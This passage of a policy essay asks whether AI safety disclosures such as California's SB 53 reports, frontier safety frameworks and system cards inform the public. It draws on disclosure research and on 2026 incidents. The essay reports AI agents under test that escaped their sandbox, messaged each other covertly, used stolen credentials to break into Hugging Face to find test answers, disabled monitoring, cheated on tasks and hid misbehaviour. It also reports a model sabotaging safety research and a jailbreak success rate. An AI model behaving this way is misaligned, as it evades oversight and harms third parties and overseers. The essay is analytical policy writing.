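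Applying these surveys to AI requires an inference. The term "frontier AI framework" could sound like a certificate, and people who hear that a company has published one may assume that an official approved it. But many people have never heard of an AI framework, so they can't be reassured by one, whereas internet users have seen links to privacy policies for years. The 2023 experiment in which shorter AI model cards slightly lowered people's trust doesn't settle the question, because it compared one card with another rather than with no card.

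### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

When advisers have a conflict of interest, as an evaluator paid by an AI developer does, the usual remedy is to require them to disclose it so that their audience can take it into account.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the disclosure of conflicts of interest using jars of coins. One participant, the estimator, briefly saw a jar from a distance and guessed how much money it held, earning more for an accurate guess. Another, the adviser, examined the jar more closely and suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, and only some of their estimators knew this.

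Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $16.50 on average, compared with about $20 for those with a hidden conflict and about $24 for those with a disclosed one. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

Cain and colleagues give two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. The strategic explanation is that advisers who expect their audience to discount the advice start from a higher figure, as a seller does before haggling. The moral explanation is that advisers may feel freer to serve themselves once they have given the other person fair warning.

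People making estimates struggle to correct for bias. Cain's doctoral thesis, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a study in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the sum as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their guesses shifted towards that year. If an obviously irrelevant number can influence an estimate, a company's own risk rating will probably influence even readers who know that the company has an interest in it.

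Later research gives less reason to worry about the people who receive the advice. In 2019, Sunita Sah published a successful replication of the team's follow-up study, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). But Sah, like the original team, found little or no evidence that disclosure made advisees less accurate. That result matters more to whether disclosure misinforms the public, because biased advice misinforms people only if they believe it.

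The evidence on laws requiring disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors, some of which *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises, is mixed. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. The reduction included generic versions, which drug companies have less reason to promote, so it is hard to tell whether patients benefited. A 2012 federal law had little effect on the average payment, but it led companies to pay larger sums to fewer doctors.

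AI evaluators also differ from the advisers in the experiment because they may lose future clients if they play down a danger and the model later causes harm. They can sometimes refuse a developer's money too, and having to disclose it gives them a reason to refuse, because they can then advertise their independence. The coin-jar experiments are evidence that disclosing evaluators' conflicts carries a risk, but they don't show whether disclosure has led any evaluator to rate an AI model more generously.

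### Bad news that is hard to read

Companies can publish bad news in a form that few people will absorb. Li (2006), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, looked for this in 55,719 American annual reports filed between 1994 and 2004. One of the two measures of readability was length. The other was the Fog Index:

> Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

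The result is roughly the number of years of schooling a reader needs. A text with 25 words per sentence and 20% long words scores 18 on the index, the point at which a text is usually considered unreadable. The average annual report scored 19.4, compared with 15.2 for a month of Wall Street Journal editorials.

Companies that lost money wrote reports that were slightly harder to read, with a Fog score 0.16 points higher than that of otherwise similar profitable companies. Li's estimate implies that their reports were also about 20% longer, or more than 4,000 extra words for a report of typical length.

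The larger effect was that profitable companies whose reports were harder to read tended to see their profits fade sooner, as one would expect if managers were hiding that a good year wouldn't last. The pattern was stronger at companies whose executives held more unexercised share options and so had more to gain from a high share price.

That still doesn't prove intent, because a temporary gain may take more explaining than a steady one. *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* (Bushee, Gow and Taylor, 2018) points out that complex language can carry useful technical information as well as hide things. *Primacy of Numbers* (Siano and Wysocki) found that the quantity of numbers in a text largely accounts for earlier results about readability. *The Fog Index in Accounting Research* (Efretuei and Hussainey), a review of 126 articles, concluded that the difficulty lies in telling a complicated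 business from deliberate obfuscation. But the suspicion has some further support, since *Earnings management and annual report readability* (Lo, Ramos and Rogo, 2017) found that companies that had probably adjusted their earnings to beat the previous year's wrote more complex discussions of their results.

Even deliberate obfuscation may not fool investors as a whole. Li found no link between a report's readability and the company's share returns over the next four years. One possible reason is that investors rely more on outside information when a report is difficult to read, as Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp found in a study publicised by the American Accounting Association (2017). They also warn that a readable report may lead investors to rely too heavily on the company's own account. This is a serious concern for short, clear formats, because a plain sentence about an AI model could discourage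 people from looking further.

Citizens have fewer outside sources about an AI model than investors have about a listed company. AI developers may also gain more from vague wording than company managers do. Li expected managers to gain little by writing obscurely about a bad year, because the report has to include the financial figures anyway. AI developers have no equivalent set of standard figures that would expose a flattering description. At least one system card has reported regressions under a reassuring headline, but one case cannot establish a general link between bad results and unclear writing. Researchers could test for a link with Li's method by comparing the wording of many system cards with the results in them, once they had agreed on what counts as a bad result.

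### Disclosure as a substitute for rules

A disclosure law can also mislead people about how well the government protects them. A contributor to The Regulatory Review called disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating" and suggested that people value even the notices they never read. They assume that a company wouldn't reveal its terms if they were too bad, because more careful customers would have driven the product off the market. In this account, people relax because they believe somebody is checking, even if nobody is.

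Stanford Law School's gap analysis makes a related charge against SB 53, arguing that managing catastrophic risk takes demonstrated capabilities, verified compliance and institutions to support them, whereas the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It rates the law's alignment with ten principles as partial for three, vague for five and absent for two. SB 1047, the law's vetoed predecessor, would have scored higher on several principles because it included mandatory audits, a dedicated regulatory board and power to block the deployment of some models.

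The scores depend on Stanford's choice of principles, and a law about catastrophic risk might reasonably omit some of them. "Intentions" also fits the frameworks better than it fits the transparency reports, which cover assessments that large developers have already made. But the criticism about the lack of verification is correct.

Citizens who hear that California regulates frontier AI could wrongly conclude that the state tests the models. Americans have made similar mistakes about privacy. In the 2022 survey, 30% believed that the federal government regulates the types of digital information companies collect, and only 24% knew that it does not. Such mistakes can weaken demand for stricter rules, though the large majority who wanted Congress to act suggests that the effect is limited.

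Illinois's audits suggest, as does accounting, that disclosure doesn't always prevent stricter rules. American policymakers responded to the accounting scandals of the early 2000s with many new disclosure requirements, but Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that accounting reforms also led firms to separate auditing from consulting.

### Why silence can mislead too

Defenders of SB 53 can point to its penalties for misleading statements and for departures from a published framework. These penalties give the documents more weight than ordinary publicity, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 shows that the state is willing to go to court.

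Penalties do less to prevent misunderstanding. The US Federal Trade Commission holds companies to the promises in their privacy policies, but people still misread the label. SB 53's good-faith exemption may protect a developer that was honestly overconfident. A company that risks a fine for breaking its framework also has a reason to promise less in the next version, the kind of evasive writing O'Neill expected.

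A stronger defence is that voluntary publication would probably be more selective. When the Federal Trade Commission studied 1,400 American websites in 1998, only 14% had any notice about what they did with personal data. Cain cites a survey of scientific articles, including medical ones, in which authors disclosed fewer than 1% of their conflicts of interest. An AI developer with an embarrassing result would be similarly tempted to leave it out. SB 53's list of required contents at least makes it easier to notice when a subject is missing.

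People also form beliefs about companies that disclose nothing. In the 2022 survey, 37% wrongly thought that the main American law on medical privacy prevents health apps from selling their users' data to marketers. Respondents could also be too suspicious, with 44% believing that some social media platforms listen to conversations through people's phones to sell them advertisements, which Turow and colleagues count as false. A fair test of SB 53 would therefore compare citizens' beliefs under the law with those they would have formed from rumour and advertising without it, not with perfect knowledge.

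## Whether the published documents contain what a citizen would need to know

Some people expect experts to read AI safety disclosures and pass on what matters to the public, while others want companies to condense their test results into short, honest labels. Neither approach will work if developers haven't written down what a citizen would want to know.

A citizen who isn't interested in the technology itself would probably want to know five things: what could go wrong with a model, how likely the company thinks that is, what the company tested and whether anyone else checked, what has already gone wrong, and whether the danger is growing.

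European law doesn't guarantee citizens any of the answers, because the public summary of training content doesn't contain them and citizens may never see even a summary of a Model Report. Citizens therefore have to rely mostly on the documents California requires and whatever companies choose to add.

### What could go wrong, and how likely it is

Companies answer the first question reasonably well. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduces the framework the company wrote to comply with SB 53. The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concentrated on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can improve itself. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September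 2025 also included harmful manipulation, meaning models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A reader of any of these policies would learn which disasters its developer worries about most.

The documents are harder to compare because they set different thresholds for serious harm. OpenAI's 2025 policy defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An event could therefore be a catastrophe under California law and still fall far short of what OpenAI's policy called severe.

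Anthropic also has two policies. Its Frontier Compliance Framework exists to satisfy the law, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what the company thinks good practice should be. SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow the framework. Anthropic could abandon a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy without breaking that duty, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both documents. A citizen who hears that Anthropic has promised something therefore needs to know which policy contains the promise, and few would think to ask.

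Companies are much less clear about how likely harm is, since ratings such as "low" have no agreed scale. OpenAI and Google built their policies around capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. Capability is only part of the risk, because a model that could help build a weapon is more dangerous if many people want one and the safeguards are weak.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them.

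One group of criteria concerns risk tolerance, which is the greatest probability of a given harm that a company is willing to accept. To take an invented example, a company might refuse to release a model if it saw more than a one in 100,000 chance per year of the model contributing to an attack that kills 50 people. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their tolerance. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure.

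Stelling and colleagues also looked for pairs of thresholds that work as an if-then rule. For example, if a model can guide a novice through a certain share of the steps in making a pathogen, its safeguards must block a certain share of requests for help. A reader could hold a company to such a rule. But companies tended to promise to develop safeguards rather than specify them in advance, and most used noncommittal phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Several measured their models' risk relative to competitors' models, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its policy.

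Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | What it covers | Median score | Score for copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a tolerance and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
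| Risk treatment | Safeguards and continued monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |

The last column matters more than the medians because a developer cannot easily claim that a commitment is impractical when a competitor has already made it. The analysis row has the lowest maximum, which suggests that nobody in the industry has worked out how to state the likelihood of these risks well. The reason may be innocent. Airlines can calculate accident rates from decades of flights, but AI developers have no record of catastrophes to count. Any probability they published would be a judgement, but they could still give a range and explain it.

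The study measures what companies wrote, not what they did. This is less of a limitation here than it would be in a study of safety, because the written policy is all that most citizens could consult. The study also gives credit for making a commitment without judging how good the commitment is. Siméon Campos, one of the evaluators, also led the work that supplied the criteria, so other experts might have chosen a different standard. The scores were also produced before SB 53 took effect.

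Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. California's SB 53 should help with this problem, because it now requires large developers to publish a justification for every material change. The law does not set a standard for these justifications, so their quality will depend on the companies.

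### What the companies tested

System cards describe testing in great detail, but outsiders can't confirm much of it. Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compared the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its researchers assessed the documents rather than the models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or private scoring methods, and others needed enormous computing power or versions of the model that customers can't use.

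The safety results matter more to a citizen than the main results on abilities, and Simula's findings about them were more worrying. The card included tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to examine AI behaviour. It had also become worse at handling conversations about self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Simula concluded that Anthropic had given these setbacks little prominence under a reassuring headline, and called this the clearest sign that the card presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

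Anthropic's launch announcement described the overall level of misaligned behaviour as "low". This may be consistent with the British result, because an average over many kinds of behaviour can stay the same while one kind gets much worse. But the two statements would give readers very different impressions, and far more people read announcements than read as far as the middle of a 319-page card.

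"Seven times more likely" is also easy to misread. It could mean an increase from 0.1% to 0.7% of tasks or from 5% to 35%, and only the second would make the model useless for safety research. To judge the result, readers need both rates and a sentence on what the model did.

The regressions are evidence for publication as well as against it. Anthropic included unflattering results from an outside tester, and Simula's researchers could criticise the headline only because Anthropic had published the details. The researchers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. They also found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google on how its models compared with competitors' and on contamination, which happens when a model has seen test questions during training. A citizen who concluded from the criticism that Anthropic was the least open of the three would be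 wrong, at least on those two subjects.

Simula criticized Anthropic for adding a background safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. A scientist who got a poor answer could have blamed the question or concluded that the problem was too hard for AI. An on-screen notice would have prevented this far better than a passage in a system card.

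### Whether things are getting better or worse

Readers can't easily use cards to follow a danger over time. Developers replace tests that become too easy for new models, and they also change the safeguards, scoring and labels. Simula's team needed five Anthropic cards to describe how the company's reporting had changed, far more than most voters will read. No frontier AI law requires a company to repeat the same safety measurement each year.

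The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores AI companies each year on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in the 2025 edition, though some of this fall may reflect new indicators and the first-time inclusion of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The index measures how much companies disclose about subjects ranging from training data to computing power, so a lower score does not mean that the models became more dangerous.

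Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people used their models after release and the effects of that use. A citizen would look to the information on use and effects for evidence of harm that has already happened. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose almost everything the index covers and stay in business. But IBM does not compete to build the most capable models, so it probably gives up less by being open than OpenAI or Google would.

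### The Hugging Face break-in

The hardest test of whether citizens can learn what has already gone wrong came in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The public did not know whose AI it was until five days later, when OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced to measure the limits of their ability. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways around the isolation and left messages for one another on an internal service. They then used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to search other organisations' computers for answers to the test. They took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited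 amount of private data. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems.

Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to models that kept trying when a task looked impossible.

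An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related system failure in early July did not know how significant those findings were. A citizen who read OpenAI's published safety policies that June could have learned how the company intended to contain its models, but not that some had already got out of containment.

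California's law did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That conclusion is understandable, because the break-in caused no reported injuries or catastrophic damage, so most of the definition of a critical safety incident did not apply.

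The only other clause that might have applied covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. A lawyer could have argued that it did apply, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls and the company had set up the test to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception. But the clause also requires the deception to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely went unnoticed.

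OpenAI was not required to publish a transparency report either. Its July 2026 announcement describes the model that did most of the damage as an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release.

A lower threshold alone would not have informed the public. OpenAI's security team received its first alert on 19 July, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on about 3 August. The report would have gone confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, and Californians might eventually have seen the incident counted in an anonymous yearly total. OpenAI's voluntary disclosure was faster and more informative in this case, because the company publicly identified itself two days after the alert.

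It is hard to know how voluntary OpenAI's disclosure was. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was reconstructing the attack, so OpenAI's role might have come out anyway. But Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had described a separate escape the day before, in which an unreleased model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Several companies were evidently willing to publish bad news that summer, but citizens had no way of knowing how much they had left unpublished.

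The announcement had practical consequences. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the governor's September order to alarm over such incidents, and says the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and the narrower SB 53, told Pho that choosing SB 53 had been a mistake. This disclosure of a real event gave politicians and voters something specific to argue about, which no framework seems to have done.

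### OpenAI's request and California's lawsuit

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under the proposal, the law would cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that try to evade a company's internal controls.

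This would close much of the gap that the break-in exposed, since the models responsible were under evaluation at the time. But the definition is narrow and might not cover the GitHub escape, for example, if the model did not compromise anyone's confidential information. It also would not tell citizens anything unless legislators changed the confidentiality rules as well.

Europe's broader definition of a serious incident also doesn't ensure that the public is informed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the AI Act, though future incidents may not be. But the report would have gone to the AI Office, not to the public.

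California then tried to get more information by other means. At the end of September it subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of an investigation into incidents involving the company's models. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

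California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, because the company knew that its models ignored instructions, cheated on tasks and tried to hide their misbehaviour. It also alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office of more than 80 occasions on which the company lost control of its agents during testing, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. In July, OpenAI had written publicly of "a small number of cases" in which its models used exposed credentials on other services. The two figures may cover different kinds of incident, since an agent can escape a test without entering anybody's account. But if the higher figure is accurate, a person who followed OpenAI's announcements that month would have badly underestimated how often its controls failed.

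The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas largely with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, had published technical and independent reports, and was being singled out for something that every major laboratory had found. OpenAI has published far more about this incident than SB 53 required, but it may still have withheld a complete list of the incidents it knew of.

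The lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. It also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them.

If California wins its case against OpenAI, other developers could become less willing to disclose incidents. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its admission that agents working inside the company had disabled monitoring. That risk is a good reason to make incident disclosure compulsory, so that companies cannot protect themselves by staying silent.

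Even officials can get the basic facts wrong. When Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states, its Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* stated that the company had "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI had explained that month that the prototype was for internal use only. This may be loose wording, but the distinction between release and internal use matters to anyone trying to understand why California's law did not apply.

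### Models that only the company uses

Companies increasingly use their strongest models to write code and carry out AI research before anyone outside can try them, and sometimes never release them. SB 53 makes large developers assess the catastrophic risks of this internal use, but the summaries they send to the state are confidential. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions that developers should answer about such models, covering their capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance.

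Some of these questions would mean little to an outsider, such as what share of the company's computing goes to internal models. Others are quite easy to follow. How long do the models work without a person steering them: seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of the changes to the company's training systems does a human expert review? Has the company checked whether a model can fool the software that monitors it? A voter could understand an answer such as "our models work alone for up to two days, and a person reviews a third of their changes", and could reasonably be alarmed or reassured by it. (Those figures are also invented.)

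Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing some answers only as high-level summaries, with sensitive details going to regulators or to outside experts under confidentiality agreements. Companies could update benchmark scores with each major internal model or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. These proposals are reasoned, but nobody has yet tested them on readers, so how much people would learn from the summaries is unknown.

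The proposal might also have missed the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. It applies to models that do privileged work for a company, such as writing code for its training systems or running its safety research. The OpenAI prototype escaped while it was being tested, which may not count as privileged work. To cover that stage, a rule for internal models would have to include models under training and evaluation, as OpenAI's own request does.

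### What companies could publish without causing harm

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as the methods a model used to defeat its safeguards. Test questions about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and publishing them lets future models learn the answers. Charnock and colleagues add a more unusual concern, that a misaligned model could read about the monitoring system and learn how to avoid it.

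Some of these dangers pass with time. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July but published its full technical report on 26 August, after it had told the makers of the affected software about the flaws. Citizens needed to know in July that the company's models had broken into another organisation, but only specialists needed to know the method, and they could wait five weeks for it.

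Protecting trade secrets justifies less secrecy than companies might want. A competitor could learn something from how a developer divides its computing power or uses AI in its training process, but very little of value from a count of safety failures or an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Charnock and colleagues also worry that revealing a large shift towards internal AI research could push competitors to speed up, which is a plausible reason to delay publishing that figure or to round it.

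SB 53 does not list embarrassment among its grounds for redaction, and the facts that damage a company's reputation are often the ones a citizen most needs. Charnock and colleagues accept that even a high-level summary cannot fully protect a company from embarrassment if its practices look bad. They argue that finding such practices early is in the developer's interest, though companies may disagree.

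Most of a citizen's questions could therefore have a useful public answer.

| Question | What a company could safely publish | What it should give only to officials or trusted experts |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong? | The kinds of harm, and the abilities that would cause concern | Instructions or technical details that would help an attacker |
| How likely is it? | A range, the period it covers and the main reasons | Weaknesses behind the estimate that the company has not yet fixed |
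| What did the company test, and who checked? | The testers' names, who paid them, the access they had, and counts of failures | Dangerous test questions, and prompts that defeat the safeguards |
| What has already gone wrong? | The company, the date, the type of event, who was affected and whether the problem is fixed | Unrepaired flaws, and private information about victims |
| Is the danger growing? | The same few measures every year, with an explanation of any change in method | Little beyond the dangerous test material itself |

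The likelihood question would remain the hardest to answer, because the companies themselves are unsure. The question about past incidents would be the easiest, because developers already know the answer. Along with the incidents, they would need to publish how many tests they ran and how closely they watched them. Otherwise the most careful company could look the most dangerous, as a well-policed college can under the Clery Act.

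## Whether watchdogs, evaluators and the press carry the contents to the public

Few people will open a system card, so most citizens can learn from one only if someone else reads it and passes on the contents. A dispute from February 2026 shows how one disclosure got from the document to the news.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February. According to Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman said it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published safety policy. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, compared that policy with the new model's system card and accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Fortune covered the accusation on 10 February.

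### The disputed clause

Under the framework, OpenAI must add several safeguards when a model is rated High for cybersecurity. One of them applies when the company uses a model on a large scale for its own work. It is meant to catch a model that deceives staff, hides its abilities or sabotages research. The Midas Project took this requirement to cover every model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI maintained that it covers only those that also have "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for long periods.

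OpenAI explained its reading in a note late in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that a High rating was enough to require the safeguard. It promised to make the narrower meaning explicit in future versions.

Other passages in the card weaken OpenAI's case. The company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. OpenAI had therefore more or less conceded that it fell short if the clause applied, so the dispute is mainly about whether the clause applied.

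OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of long-range autonomy in the model, but that it also lacked a robust test for such autonomy and relied on substitutes. In the cybersecurity chapter, it interpreted some results as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress over tens of hours of analysis.

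OpenAI also applied two standards of proof. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had not seen evidence of it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would probably have needed the safeguard even under its own reading of the clause.

None of this proves a breach. A court might accept OpenAI's account of what it meant, and the company's internal experts had agreed that the model lacked the necessary autonomy. But a reader who compared the card with the framework could have understood the dispute fairly well.

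### What readers of the news could learn

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, gave Fortune's readers a reasonable outline of the dispute. The article reported that a named group had accused OpenAI of skipping a promised safeguard, that OpenAI denied breaking the law but called its own wording "ambiguous", and that the company had no definitive test for autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

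Readers of the article could not tell whether OpenAI had broken the law. They could not judge the disputed clause themselves because the article did not quote it. The article stated as fact that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, although OpenAI rejects that reading. It also left out that the clause concerns the company's internal use of a model, so a Codex subscriber could easily have concluded that the product on sale lacked a safety feature.

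The article reported an accusation, which makes an easier story than a test result. It did not mention OpenAI's admission about its monitoring, or a result in the same card that may matter more to the public. Britain's AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to write a prompt that got past the safeguards on 78% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests, given up to 200 attempts at each.

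Fortune updated the article the day it appeared. It changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim, moved the denial higher, and clarified the purpose of OpenAI's note. Fortune kept the accusation but changed the emphasis, which can matter as much as the facts to people who read only the headline and the first few lines.

Copies do not always include such changes. The headline of AllMind's summary for investors, *OpenAI appears to have violated California's AI safety law*, presents the breach as likely and attributes the claim to a watchdog only at the end. An anonymous web article, *California's AI Safety Law Gets Its First Test Case*, is far less accurate. It attributes the complaint to the wrong group, accuses OpenAI of failing to register an "incident reporting protocol", and describes fines of up to $25 million per violation for companies with more than $10 billion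 in revenue. SB 53 does not require this registration, and its maximum penalty is $1 million. The revenue threshold is $500 million, according to a summary by the law firm O'Melveny.

### The dispute after February

The break-in at Hugging Face revived the argument in July. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that models capable of hacking another company for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. His question is fair for the models involved in July, but the break-in is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model.

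Several experts told Fortune that the July models might even have reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI's policy requires it to halt development. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's specific questions about this. Johnston acknowledged that the definition of "Critical" was also open to dispute, because it refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not qualify.

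In February, Fortune described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California. In July, the same reporter called the framework voluntary "rather than a legal requirement". OpenAI chooses what to promise, but SB 53 requires it to keep the promises in its framework. In February, the company reportedly disputed what the clause meant, not whether it was bound by it. Someone who read both articles might not know whether OpenAI was accused of breaking the law or only a voluntary promise.

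The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, a charge similar to the Midas Project's. But the suit rests on laws older than SB 53, so a judge could decide the case without ruling on what the February clause meant.

### Watchdogs, newsletters and newsrooms

Watchdog groups are good at comparing what a company promised with what it did. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes other cases from Watchtower, the Midas Project's tracker. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. In February 2026, it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about evaluations,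 a spokesperson replied that the older model's evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had run more tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that customers had already been using this new model without a published evaluation.

Watchdogs have limited access. In this exchange, The Midas Project could spot an inconsistency and ask about it, but it could not inspect Google's tests or prove which model was running. Watchdogs also want stricter rules, so they have a reason to look for failures and will seldom tell readers when a company keeps its word.

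Those who relay the disclosures also make mistakes. Gallagher writes that xAI's policy barred any model that lies more than half the time on a particular test, and that the company later released one with an "honesty rate" of 49%. The context suggests that 49% was the rate of lying, which would put the model just inside the limit. Read literally, an honesty rate of 49% would put it over the limit.

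Specialist newsletters explain the documents in more depth. Gallagher reports that two newsletter writers, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, studied the disputed clause and found it unambiguous. But a newsletter may depend on one person's time. OpenAI announced a programme for outside evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) published a detailed assessment, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 12 days later and said that travel had delayed it. Most readers of these newsletters probably follow AI closely already.

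General news organisations reach everyone else, and they can be faster. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) appeared two days after the same announcement and made the same main criticism, that OpenAI was offering less access than it had promised. When California sued OpenAI, a San Diego television station's website carried the Associated Press report, Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the next day. People who had never heard of a system card could come across the report while reading local news.

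In these few examples, only accusations, lawsuits and broken promises reached a wide audience. A regression reported in the middle of a system card reaches the public mainly when somebody turns it into one of these. This is better than no coverage, but it gives citizens a poor idea of how common problems are, because they hear about disputes but not about tests that went well or failures that nobody noticed.

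Company ratings, such as SaferAI's scores and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, are easier for newsrooms to use because a score fits in a headline. Readers can easily mistake these scores for measures of how dangerous a company's models are. Both ratings depend largely on published documents, so a company could raise its score by writing a better policy without making its models safer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

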